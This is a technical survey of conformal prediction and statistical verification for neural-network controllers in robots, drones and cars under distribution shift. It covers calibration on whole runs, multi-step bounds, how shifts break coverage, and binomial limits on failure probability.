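# Distribution-free prediction intervals and runtime monitoring for learned controllers under distribution shift

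## Learned controllers and how deployment can differ from training

A learned controller is a control policy, usually a neural network, that engineers train rather than design by hand. It turns sensor readings into commands for a physical machine such as a drone, a car or a robot arm. Engineers test the controller in a simulator or at a test site and then deploy it somewhere else, where the light, the wear on the motors or the people nearby may differ. Researchers call this distribution shift. It matters for safety because most evidence about what a controller will do comes from tests done before deployment.

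### The closed loop and its runs

A controller works inside a loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings. Perception software, often a neural network too, turns the measurements into an estimate of the state, which includes the machine's position and speed and any nearby objects. The controller maps that estimate to a command. The machine, which control engineers call the plant, responds according to its dynamics, while the environment also affects it through wind, friction and other moving objects. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats.

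*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) uses a delivery drone as its running example. A perception system locates the drone and the objects around it, a prediction module estimates what nearby agents will do, a planner picks a manoeuvre, and low-level controllers drive the propellers. The paper also describes a household robot arm in which a single network replaces all these stages, turning camera images into arm movements.

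Each command changes what the sensors measure next, so testing the network on separate images doesn't reliably show how it will perform in flight. Sinha and colleagues observe that missing a distant bird rarely matters, while missing a nearby tree can cause a crash. Errors also cluster within trips. Engineers train a perception network on shuffled images from many trips in varied weather, but a car will probably meet only one kind of weather on any one trip. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in the shuffled set and nearly all the misses occur in fog, it will miss far more than 1% on a foggy trip, one after another.

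The natural object of study is therefore the whole run, or trajectory: the sequence of states the system passes through from start to finish. Runs vary, because starting points, wind and sensor noise vary, so a run is a random draw from a trajectory distribution:

$$X := (X_0, X_1, \ldots, X_T) \sim \mathcal{D}$$

Here $X_t$ is the state of the system at time step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of runs in deployment. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes nothing about the form of $\mathcal{D}$ except that runs end. The available data are K independent runs from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_0$, typically a simulator's, and distribution shift means that $\mathcal{D}$ differs from $\mathcal{D}_0$. Each run counts as one data point, however many time steps it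 contains, because the states within a run depend on one another.

### Why a neural network makes proofs hard

For a simple hand-designed controller, an engineer can often write a short formula that gives the next state from the current one, and use it to prove, for example, that the distance to the target always shrinks. This approach can fail even without a neural network. Zhao and colleagues note that formal verification of general cyber-physical systems (software coupled to physical machinery) is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm settles every case.

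A neural network controller has no short formula to check. Its output comes from thousands or millions of simple units in layers, and an exact check has to account for the many combinations in which those units can switch on and off. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe the complexity of learned components as a major bottleneck for traditional model-based verification. In tutorial slides with the same title, Lindemann and Deshmukh say that some existing methods do not scale to large systems and some are overly conservative, meaning their bounds are too loose to confirm that a safe system is safe.

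Controllers that use camera images are harder to verify. A drone's position and velocity fit into six numbers, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) reports that well-known tools for verifying networks in a control loop, including NNV, POLAR, ReachNN and Verisig, assume that the controller's input is a low-dimensional state vector. There is also no equation that gives the image a real camera will take from a given position. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) finds that few studies of closed-loop safety handle camera images directly.

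Some researchers replace the camera with a model. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides the set of starting states into cells and simulates many samples from each cell in search of a violation. It also bounds the images that a learned model of the camera can produce, then the commands the controller can issue for those images, then the states that can follow. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) bounds how far each pixel can change when objects in the scene shift or turn in specified ways, and passes those bounds through the controller and the dynamics. In both cases, the proof covers only the images that the model or the list of transformations allows, which may not include images taken through a scratched lens.

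The most basic difficulty is that training lowers the average error on the examples engineers collected but does not limit the output on inputs unlike them. Sinha and colleagues report that classification networks are often confidently wrong on such inputs. They also call provable safety guarantees "virtually unattainable" without restrictive assumptions, because nobody can list everything in a robot's environment that affects its learned parts. Any guarantee for a learned controller therefore depends on an assumption about deployment conditions, and its practical value depends on how believable that assumption is.

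### Kinds of distribution shift

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) sort shifts by which part of the controller's interaction with its environment changed. The parts are the initial state, the observation mechanism (how a state becomes a sensor reading), the transition dynamics, the reward, and the implementation of the policy, which changes, for instance, when engineers round a network's numbers to fit a smaller chip. The reward matters while a controller is still learning, whereas a change in any of the other parts can alter the runs of a finished controller.

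A deployed controller may start a run in a state it did not encounter in training. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten vision-language-action policies, networks that map camera images and a written instruction to arm movements. They used simulated robot-arm tasks from an existing benchmark, LIBERO, and changed one condition at a time. A policy called π0 completed 94.2% of the tasks under the original conditions and 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Adding objects to the scene reduced success only slightly for several of the policies, but success dropped sharply when the experimenters moved the target object, apparently because the networks had learned where it usually stood.

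When the dynamics change, the same command in the same state leads to a different next state. The standard case is the gap between simulator and reality. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) point out in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* that a simulator implicitly fixes a distribution over runs. The real machine may not follow that distribution. In a preliminary diagnosis on a real robot, *RobustVLA* (2025) traces large failures of its baseline policies to minor deviations such as motor calibration errors, communication jitter and actuator delays. Dynamics can also drift after deployment, as when a drone's actuators slowly degrade.

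Sensor data can change even when the robot and its task stay the same. A camera may be knocked out of place, or a drone whose vision system learned from daytime images may fly at night. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports trials on a real robot with the camera in a position not used in training. On a task with a headphone stand, which needs fine alignment, the baseline policy succeeded in 5 of 30 trials, and a policy trained to act consistently across camera views succeeded in 14 of 30. The second policy succeeded in all 30 trials with a laptop lid, which is larger and tolerates more error, so the effect of moving the camera depends heavily on the task.

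Sensor data may even show no sign of a shift. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent in a world with two positions, left and right, and a camera that reports which one the agent is in. At first the camera is accurate, and 70% of runs begin on the left. Then the share of runs that begin on the left drops to 30%, and at the same time the camera starts swapping the two sides. It still reports "left" at the start of 70% of runs, although every reading is now wrong. The mismatch can be detected only when the agent moves.

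Other agents may behave differently from those in the data. Zhao and colleagues calibrate on runs from a drone swarm in which every drone follows the nominal strategy, then consider a swarm in which one drone deliberately departs from it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an example that involves no malice, in which a hospital robot moves from dealing with staff to dealing with patients.

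Finally, the controller itself can cause the shift. Sinha and colleagues describe engineers who learn models from a drone's slow, cautious flights and then use them to fly the drone aggressively, where the models are dangerously inaccurate. Wibowo and colleagues would not count this as a distribution shift if learning alone changed the policy. The label matters little for a guarantee about runs, because $\mathcal{D}$ differs from $\mathcal{D}_0$ either way.

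Robustness to one of these changes is weak evidence of robustness to another. A policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeds in 88.1% of runs with added sensor noise but in 9.8% of runs with a changed camera pose. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released policies on the original LIBERO tasks and on the LIBERO-Plus variations. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of the three policies that met the paper's conditions for strict comparison.

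| Policy | Original tasks | Camera changed | Robot changed | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 / OpenPI | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 |
| FastWAM | 96.6 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 94.2 |

Fei and colleagues, who built the variations, define the "robot" column as a new starting pose of the arm, while Wang and colleagues describe it as a change in the robot's appearance or embodiment. GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM are little more than one point apart on the original tasks, but GR00T-N1.7 is about 20 points better when the camera changes and about 34 points worse when the robot changes. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the scores on the original tasks. All of these results come from simulation, and a failed task is usually not a dangerous one.

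### Kinds of verification and guarantee

Verification checks a system's behaviour against a specification, which states precisely what the system must do or avoid during a run, such as "always stay 0.5 m away from obstacles". Offline verification does this for the whole system before deployment. Lindemann and colleagues describe an exhaustive form that checks all possible behaviours. This often takes too much computation for systems with learned parts, so statistical methods require only a fraction 1 − δ of behaviours to meet the specification, where δ is the permitted failure probability.

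Runtime verification examines only the present run. At step $t$ a program has the states up to $X_t$ and checks whether all possible continuations satisfy the specification. The verdict is often inconclusive. For example, a drone two metres from a wall has not hit it but still might. Predictive methods forecast the rest of the run to give a more useful answer sooner. Engineers also use runtime verification before deployment, for testing and debugging (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, *Introduction to Runtime Verification*), so the name refers more to the single run being examined than to when the examination happens. Runtime verification is appealing under distribution shift because the observed states come from $\mathcal{D}$ itself, but it has only one partial run to go on and leaves little time to react.

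A guarantee can be worst-case or probabilistic. A worst-case guarantee covers every run that starts in a stated set and meets only disturbances within stated limits. It needs no probabilities, but it no longer applies when a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, exceeds those limits. Under a probabilistic guarantee, a run drawn from a stated distribution meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − δ. This allows for rare extremes, but the guarantee no longer applies when the distribution changes, even if no single run looks unusual. It also permits some failures. With δ = 0.05, a delivery service could have about 500 violations in 10,000 flights without contradicting the guarantee. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a violation causes, which could range from a late parcel to an injured pedestrian.

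Four tools supply such guarantees or parts of them. Conformal prediction uses K calibration runs, which engineers held out from training, and a score for how badly a prediction matched each run. Given a permitted failure probability δ, it computes a bound C that the next run's score should exceed with probability at most δ. A robustness margin ρ is positive if a run satisfies a specification and negative if it violates it, and its size measures how far the run is from the borderline. Reachability analysis takes a set of starting states and a description of the dynamics and the controller, and computes a set that contains every state the system can reach within a fixed time, usually along with some it cannot reach. A runtime monitor checks the run so far and returns a verdict or a warning. These tools can be combined, as in the monitor that Zhao and colleagues built, which forecasts the rest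 of a run and uses conformal prediction to bound the error that the forecast can cause in the robustness margin.

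## How calibration runs become a prediction interval

A conformal prediction interval is a margin around an ordinary forecast, such as a neural network's estimate of a drone's altitude two seconds from now. The forecast errors on the calibration runs determine how wide the margin is.

Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer's original method of conformal prediction requires retraining the predictor for every candidate value of the unknown quantity, which is rarely practical with a neural network. Split conformal prediction, which *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) traces to Papadopoulos and colleagues, needs only one round of training. Lindemann and colleagues use it throughout their survey of verification and control.

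### From scores to a bound

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a predictor μ on one set of runs. From an input u, such as the first second of a flight, it computes a forecast μ(u) of some quantity y, such as the altitude two seconds later.
2. Apply the predictor to the K calibration runs. For each run i, compute a nonconformity score, which is larger when the forecast was worse. The simplest is the absolute error, $R^{(i)} = |y^{(i)} - \mu(u^{(i)})|$.
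3. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest.
4. Let C be the score with rank $p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. If p is larger than K, no such score exists and C is infinite.

The interval for a new run goes from μ(u) − C to μ(u) + C. With K = 99 and δ = 0.05, p is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.95 m and the network forecasts an altitude of 12 m, the interval goes from 11.05 m to 12.95 m. C would stay the same even if the four largest scores were far larger.

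The calibration runs must be separate from the training runs because training makes errors small on the examples it uses. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues warn in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) that intervals built from training errors can "grossly undercover", meaning they contain the true value much less often than they should.

The score can be any number the user can compute the same way for every run. Lindemann and colleagues simulate a robot that must come within 0.6 units of two places whose positions it knows only through noisy sensors. Their score is the larger of the two sensor errors. Once they have C, they plan a path that comes within 0.6 − C of the sensed positions, which leaves room for a sensor error of up to C. They repeated the calibration 500 times for each of three values of K, with a target of 95%. The new sensor error stayed within C in 96.3%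 of repetitions with K = 100, 94.7% with K = 500 and 95.7% with K = 1,000. Differences of about one percentage point are normal for 500 repetitions.

### The rank argument

Let $R^{(0)}$ be the score of the new run, and assume for now that it and the K calibration scores are all different. Since C is the p-th smallest calibration score, $R^{(0)}$ exceeds C exactly when at least p calibration scores lie below it. Its rank among all K + 1 scores, counted from the smallest, is one more than the number of calibration scores below it. So the new score is at most C exactly when its rank is at most p.

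Exchangeability enters at the next step. If reordering the K + 1 scores leaves their joint distribution unchanged, the new score is equally likely to have any of the K + 1 ranks. Since p of those ranks keep it within C,

$$\mathrm{Prob}(R^{(0)} \le C) = \frac{p}{K+1} = \frac{\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil}{K+1} \ge 1-\delta.$$

In the example, this is 95/100. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) makes the same argument by noting that the new score is equally likely to fall into any of the gaps between the sorted calibration scores, counting the open ranges below the lowest score and above the highest as gaps.

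The runs are assumed to be exchangeable. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains that exchangeable data give exchangeable scores because one fixed function scores every data point. If an engineer adjusts the predictor to reduce the calibration scores and then reuses the same runs, their scores are no longer exchangeable with the next run's score, because the predictor now fits those runs better than it will fit the next one.

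The interval is valid even if the predictor is inaccurate or its errors don't follow a bell curve. A poor predictor has large errors, so C is large and the interval may be too wide to use. The probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration runs and the new run, so for one particular set of 99 calibration runs it may be somewhat above or below 95%.

The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new score. With K = 100, the ordinary 95th percentile is the 95th smallest score, and the new score is at or below it with probability 95/101, or about 94.1%. The formula instead picks the 96th smallest score, which raises the probability to 96/101, just over 95%.

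Rounding up adds less than one rank, so coverage cannot go far above the target either:

$$1-\delta \;\le\; \mathrm{Prob}(R^{(0)} \le C) \;\le\; 1-\delta+\frac{1}{K+1}.$$

With K = 99, the upper limit is 96%. Lei and colleagues proved an upper limit of this form for scores with a continuous distribution, which rules out ties. Ties could occur if, for example, the score is the number of pedestrians a detector missed. According to *Conformal Cascade* (2026), tied scores can raise coverage above the upper limit, while the lower limit still holds. Too much coverage is safer than too little, although the intervals may be wider than necessary.

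C is finite only if p is at most K, which requires

$$K \ge \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

The minimum is 19 runs for δ = 0.05, 99 for δ = 0.01 and 999 for δ = 0.001. At the minimum, C is the largest score in the calibration set, so a single bad run determines the width of every later interval. This is a good reason to collect more than the minimum when possible.

### Why the unit is a run

The rank argument does not apply when the 99 calibration scores are successive forecast errors from one long flight, because it requires the next error to be equally likely to take any rank among the hundred. If a gust disturbs the drone at step 97, the errors at steps 98 and 99 are probably large too, and so is the next one. That next error is then likely to rank high. Shuffling the steps would also produce impossible flights, with the drone jumping back and forth between distant positions.

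Whole flights can be exchangeable even though the steps within them are not. If each flight is an independent draw from the same distribution, reordering the flights does not change their joint distribution. For this reason, *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier work in calibrating on complete runs. Independence between flights still needs checking. If engineers make all 99 flights with one set of motors that wears down, the later flights differ systematically from the earlier ones and the flights are no longer exchangeable.

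### Covering every step of a run

A planner that must avoid a pedestrian for the next few seconds needs a bound on the forecast error at every time step, and all of these bounds must hold in the same run. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the forecast and the true position at step t, and let T be the number of steps. The aim is to find bounds $C_1, \ldots, C_T$ such that

$$\mathrm{Prob}(e_t \le C_t \text{ for all } t = 1, \ldots, T) \ge 1-\delta.$$

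One way is to calibrate each step separately with a smaller failure probability, δ/T. The chance that at least one of the T steps fails is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound, or Boole's inequality), so it is at most δ. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) obtains its bounds for planning among moving agents this way.

The method needs many calibration runs. Dividing δ = 0.05 equally among 50 steps gives each step a failure probability of 0.001, so K must be at least 999. Hashemi and colleagues point out that some earlier work on reachable sets also bounded each component of the state separately, which divides δ further. For a drone with six state components over 50 steps, each bound would have a failure probability of 0.05/300, and K would have to be at least 5,999.

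The resulting bounds are also wider than necessary, because adding the probabilities counts a run once for every step at which it fails. Errors cluster within runs, so the true share of failed runs is well below the sum.

The alternative is to give each run a single score, the largest of its scaled errors:

$$R = \max_{t = 1, \ldots, T} \frac{e_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is a positive number that reflects the usual size of errors at step t. The engineer sorts these K scores and finds C as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest scaled error in a new run is at most C, so $e_t \le C\sigma_t$ at every step. This argument doesn't need a union bound, and the minimum K stays at 19 for any horizon. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) proves both versions and notes that the maximum scores of exchangeable runs are exchangeable,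 which is the only condition the rank argument requires.

The scales matter because forecasts usually get worse further ahead. Suppose errors are typically around 0.1 m at step 1 and 2 m at step 50. Without scaling, step 50 determines the maximum in almost every run, so a bound of perhaps 2.6 m applies to step 1 as well. With $\sigma_1 = 0.1$ m, $\sigma_{50} = 2$ m and C = 1.3, the bounds are 0.13 m at step 1 and 2.6 m at step 50.

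Lindemann and colleagues describe a quick method that sets the scale $\sigma_t$ to the largest error at step t in a separate set of runs. Cleaveland and colleagues solve an optimisation problem to find the scales that minimise the bound on the separate runs. In the survey's pedestrian example, the optimised scales gave the smallest regions but took about 0.08 seconds to compute, compared with 0.00016 seconds for the quick method. Hashemi and colleagues learn the weights while they train the predictor. The scales must not come from the calibration runs, because each run's score would then depend on the other runs.

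Both groups compared the union bound with the maximum score at δ = 0.05. The pedestrian paths come from a crowd simulator, and the altitude data come from simulated F-16 jets pulling up to avoid the ground. The table shows the share of new runs that stayed within the bounds at every step.

| Test | Steps | Union bound | Maximum of scaled errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, Lindemann and colleagues | 20 | 0.994 | 0.946 |
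| Pedestrians, Cleaveland and colleagues | 20 | 0.9945 | 0.9558 |
| F-16 altitude, Cleaveland and colleagues | 25 | 0.993 | 0.953 |

Lindemann and colleagues describe their coverage of 0.946 as matching the 0.95 target, though it is slightly lower. The union bound gets higher coverage by using larger regions than the target requires. A robot that has to stay out of an oversized circle around every pedestrian may find no path.

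The maximum score shrank the regions more for the pedestrians than for the jets. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to the longer tail of the pedestrian errors, which include a few very large values. The union bound uses a point much further out in that tail, at 1 − δ/T. When they set aside 400 of their 1,000 F-16 runs for the scales instead of 100, the regions shrank slightly, but coverage varied more between trials because fewer runs remained for calibration.

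All these bounds apply only at the time steps, and a drone can move between them. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) covers the times in between by using a known limit L on how fast the state can change. The error at any moment is at most the distance from a measured position to the forecast for that moment, plus L times the time between the two. For each moment, the paper takes the smallest such value over all measurements and divides it by a scale. The score is the maximum of these results over the run. If a drone flies at up to 5 m/s and its position is measured every 0.2 seconds, every moment is within 0.1 seconds of a measurement, so the added term is at most 0.5 m.

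### Wider intervals where prediction is harder

Scaling by time step still gives every run the same margin at a given step, even though a drone's path is much easier to forecast in calm air than in gusty wind. A margin that covers 95% of all runs will therefore tend to be too wide for the easy runs and too narrow for the difficult ones.

One remedy is to let the scale depend on the input. The engineer trains a second model, σ(u), to estimate the size of the error for input u, and uses the score $|y - \mu(u)|/\sigma(u)$. The interval is then μ(u) ± Cσ(u). If σ(u) triples in gusty wind, the margin triples too.

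*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) instead trains a model to predict the two ends of the interval directly. A quantile is a value below which a given share of outcomes falls. For δ = 0.05, the model estimates the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of y for each input, $q_{lo}(u)$ and $q_{hi}(u)$. Training penalizes errors in the two directions unequally. For the 97.5% quantile, an outcome above the estimate is penalized 39 times as heavily as one equally far below, which pushes the estimate up until only about one outcome in 40 lies above it.

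These estimates come with no guarantee for a finite amount of data, and Romano and colleagues found that intervals from neural networks alone can fall well short of their target. They therefore calibrate them with the score

$$R^{(i)} = \max\big(q_{lo}(u^{(i)}) - y^{(i)},\; y^{(i)} - q_{hi}(u^{(i)})\big).$$

The score is the distance from the true value to the nearer end of the estimated interval, positive if the value lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. Ranking the scores in the usual way gives C, and the final interval goes from $q_{lo}(u) - C$ to $q_{hi}(u) + C$. C is positive if the estimated intervals were too narrow, which widens them, and negative if they were wider than necessary, which shrinks them.

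Romano and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data whose spread varied strongly with the input, with a target of 90% coverage. All three covered between 91% and 92% of the test points. The fixed-width intervals had a length of 2.91, the intervals with a learned scale averaged 2.86, and those from conformalized quantile regression averaged 1.99. Conformalized quantile regression also produced shorter intervals than its competitors across eleven real datasets. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) found that it typically gave tighter intervals than a rival method that also combines quantiles with conformal prediction, although Candès co-wrote both papers. These experiments predicted single numbers rather than controller runs, so the size of the gain may differ for controllers.

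The correction C is the same for every input, so the intervals adapt only as well as the trained quantiles do. If the model fails to learn that gusts make flights harder to predict, average coverage still holds, but the interval will be too narrow in gusts. No method can guarantee 95% coverage for every input without further assumptions.

### How a shift breaks the argument

If altitude errors in the simulator are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m, then C, the 95th smallest error from the 99 calibration runs, is 0.95 m on average, and a new simulated run stays within C with probability 95%. If the real drone flies in a steady wind that the simulator leaves out, and this wind adds 0.2 m to every error, the real errors lie between 0.2 m and 1.2 m. The probability that a new real run stays within C then falls to 75%.

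The sorting and the formula for p work as before, but the new score no longer has an equal chance of every rank. Ranks 96 to 100 should have a combined probability of 5%, but the added 0.2 m raises it to 25%. C doesn't change, because it depends only on the calibration runs, so an engineer checking the calculation would see no sign of the problem.

Coverage can also fall when every type of run in deployment appeared in calibration, because the mix can change. Suppose that 10% of the calibration flights were windy, and that the error exceeds C on 1% of calm flights and 41% of windy ones, or 5% of calibration flights overall. If half the flights in deployment are windy, the error exceeds C on 21% of them overall, even though the windy flights are like those in the calibration set.

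Some shifts do not reduce coverage. If the deployed drone flies at night but its forecasts depend only on satellite positioning, the runs may look very different to a camera while the errors keep the same distribution. If deployment is easier than the simulator, the errors shrink and coverage rises above the target. The effect on coverage depends on how much the distribution of the scores changes around C.

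One way to measure the change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the steady-wind example, the distance between the simulated and real error distributions is 0.2. Coverage fell from 95% to 75%, the largest drop possible at that distance.

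## What a coverage guarantee says about safety

Even if deployment conditions match calibration exactly, a 95% coverage guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected and the runs that might follow. It also applies only to how often the score exceeds C, not to how often or how badly the system fails.

### One calibration set among many

Engineers usually calibrate once and then use the same C for thousands of flights, so they care about the coverage of that particular C.

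If the runs are independent and the scores have a continuous distribution, this coverage varies in a known way. Replace each calibration score with the probability that a new score is no larger. This gives K independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever distribution the scores had. Since C is the score with rank p, its coverage is the p-th smallest of these numbers, which follows a Beta distribution, a standard family on the range from 0 to 1:

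$$\mathrm{Prob}(R^{(0)} \le C \mid R^{(1)}, \ldots, R^{(K)}) \sim \mathrm{Beta}(p,\; K+1-p)$$

For K = 99 and δ = 0.05, the coverage from a given calibration set follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution, with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.022. About 44% of calibration sets give coverage below 95%, and about one in 40 gives coverage below 90%. With a set in that last group, an engineer should expect more than 1,000 misses in 10,000 flights instead of 500, and could not detect the problem from the calibration data. With K = 1,000, the standard deviation falls to about 0.007.

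Lindemann and colleagues describe how to check this in simulation. For their robot with noisy sensors, they tested the C from each of the 500 calibrations on 500 new data points and plotted a histogram of the coverage values. With enough repetitions and test points, such a histogram takes the shape of the Beta distribution.

### Guarding against an unlucky calibration set

Engineers can instead ask for a C that reaches the target for nearly every calibration set. If β is the permitted chance of an unlucky set, the requirement is

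$$\mathrm{Prob}_K\big(\mathrm{Prob}(R^{(0)} \le C) \ge 1-\delta\big) \ge 1-\beta,$$

where the outer probability is over the K calibration runs and the inner one is over the new run. Statisticians call this calibration-conditional or training-conditional coverage, and the ordinary guarantee marginal coverage.

The simplest way to get it is to raise the quantile level from 1 − δ to

$$1-\delta+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2K}}.$$

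The added term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a proportion in a sample is likely to be from the true probability. With K = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the term raises the level from 0.95 to about 0.998, so C is the second-largest of the 1,000 scores.

That correction is more cautious than necessary. Lindemann and colleagues give another, $\sqrt{2\delta\ln(1/\beta)/K} + 2\ln(1/\beta)/K$, which works better when δ is small. One can also use the Beta distribution directly to find the lowest rank that meets the requirement. The table compares the results for the same K, δ and β.

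| Method | Quantile level | Rank of C among 1,000 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal coverage only | 0.950 | 951 |
| Direct search with the Beta distribution | 0.965 | 966 |
| Correction for small δ | 0.981 | 982 |
| Hoeffding correction | 0.998 | 999 |

The choice between the Hoeffding correction and the direct search matters even more when there are few runs. For these values of δ and β, the Hoeffding correction needs about K = 960 runs to give a finite C, while the direct search needs only 90.

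### Rare situations

A good calibration set doesn't ensure good coverage in every situation. Suppose someone walks under the drone on 2% of flights, and the forecast error exceeds C on all of those flights and on 3% of the others. Coverage is still 95% overall, but the interval fails every time a person is at risk. A calibration set of 99 flights would contain only about two such flights, too few to influence C much.

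Coverage of 95% for each input u separately would prevent this, but it requires further assumptions, such as the finite set of possible inputs that Lindemann and colleagues mention. An exact combination of wind, light and position almost never recurs, so the calibration set contains no other run with the same input. Runs in similar conditions help only if errors change gradually from one condition to the next, which is an assumption about the distribution. A method that assumed nothing would have to allow for errors of any size, so its interval would be infinitely wide.

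If the list of situations is short, engineers can calibrate separately for each one. Each situation then needs at least 19 calibration runs for δ = 0.05. If a situation occurs in 2% of flights, collecting 19 runs would take about 950 flights, unless engineers stage the situation deliberately. Separate calibration also protects only against the situations that someone thought to list.

This misunderstanding also occurs outside robotics. The first misconception listed in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) is that conformal prediction provides "individualized uncertainty".

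### How bad a miss is

Two drones can have the same C of 1 m and the same 95% coverage, yet when their errors exceed C, one exceeds it by 10 cm and the other by 30 m. C estimates what is called in finance the value at risk of the scores, the level that a share 1 − δ of them stays below. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) note the common criticism that value at risk does not account for anything beyond that level. They also bound the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share δ of outcomes.

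Bounding that average requires a known maximum cost, because otherwise a cost too rare to appear in the sample could be large enough to raise the average above any stated bound. The method of Vincent and colleagues gives this maximum a weight of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2K)}/\delta$. For δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the weight is still about 30% with K = 10,000 runs. With the same δ and β but fewer than 922 runs, the method returns the assumed maximum. So a distribution-free bound on severity is possible, but it depends heavily on the maximum cost that the engineer supplies.

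### The dispute over failure probabilities

Coverage can support a safety claim if a planner uses it. If the planner keeps a margin of C around every obstacle, a collision requires an error larger than C, so the probability of a collision is at most δ. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) similarly uses calibration-conditional coverage to bound the prediction error of a model fitted to data.

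Some control researchers instead run a finished controller many times and count the failures to get an upper limit on its failure probability q. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) studied a neural network's estimate of the starting states from which a system cannot avoid a collision. They sampled starting states that the network marked as safe and simulated a run from each. For three cars that must avoid one another, 731 of 3,684,118 samples were unsafe. They concluded, with 90% confidence, that at least 99.979% of the region the network marked as safe was safe.

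Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that such conclusions rest on a misreading of conformal prediction. They criticise Lin and Bansal, Vincent and colleagues, and a later paper by Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal. They argue that a bound on how often a prediction set misses the true outcome does not estimate q, because the set can meet its coverage target by including every possible outcome often enough.

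The example has two calibration runs, each scored 0 if safe and 1 if unsafe, and C is the smaller score. If at least one run was safe, C is 0 and the prediction for the next run is "safe". If both were unsafe, C is 1 and the prediction is "safe or unsafe", which is always right but gives no information. The calibration-conditional theorem states that, with probability at least δ² over the two calibration runs, the prediction will be right with probability at least 1 − δ.

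Now let δ = 0.3 and q = 0.5. The prediction "safe" is right only half the time, short of the 70% target. The useless prediction meets the target and occurs when both runs fail, which has probability 0.25. This exceeds 0.3² = 0.09, so the theorem holds. But an engineer who sees one safe run and one unsafe run gets the prediction "safe" and might conclude with 9% confidence that q is at most 0.3, which is false. Coppola and Mazo confirmed the pattern in a simulation with 99 values of δ and 50,000 pairs of calibration runs for each. When q was slightly above δ, only the useless predictions met the target.

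### Binomial limits

Coppola and Mazo recommend the standard statistical tool for this problem, a binomial confidence interval. The method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 asks how large q could be before the observed number of failures would be surprisingly low. If k of K independent runs failed, the upper limit is the value $\bar q$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{K}{i}\, \bar q^{\,i} (1-\bar q)^{K-i} = \beta.$$

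The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the failure probability is $\bar q$. With no failures the equation reduces to $(1-\bar q)^K = \beta$, so

$$\bar q = 1-\beta^{1/K}.$$

For 300 runs without a failure and β = 0.05, the limit is 0.99%. A single failure would raise it to about 1.6%. Showing that q is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

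Coppola and Mazo correctly identify a flaw in Lin and Bansal's conformal proof. The theorem requires an error rate chosen in advance, but Lin and Bansal set it to (k + 1)/(K + 1) after counting k failures in K runs. They also derive an average safety probability of at least (K − k)/(K + 1). After 300 runs without a failure, this would put the failure probability per run, q, at no more than 1/301, or 0.33%. But a controller with q = 0.5% has a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and the bound would then be false.

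The objection affects the final numbers less. Lin and Bansal's formula for a limit with stated confidence is the same as Clopper and Pearson's, so their figure of 99.979% holds if the samples are independent. Vincent and colleagues prove their limit on q directly from the binomial distribution, without conformal prediction. They also tested it on a simulated walking robot by computing 1,000 limits at 80% confidence, each from 100 runs. At least 80% of the limits were above the true failure rate.

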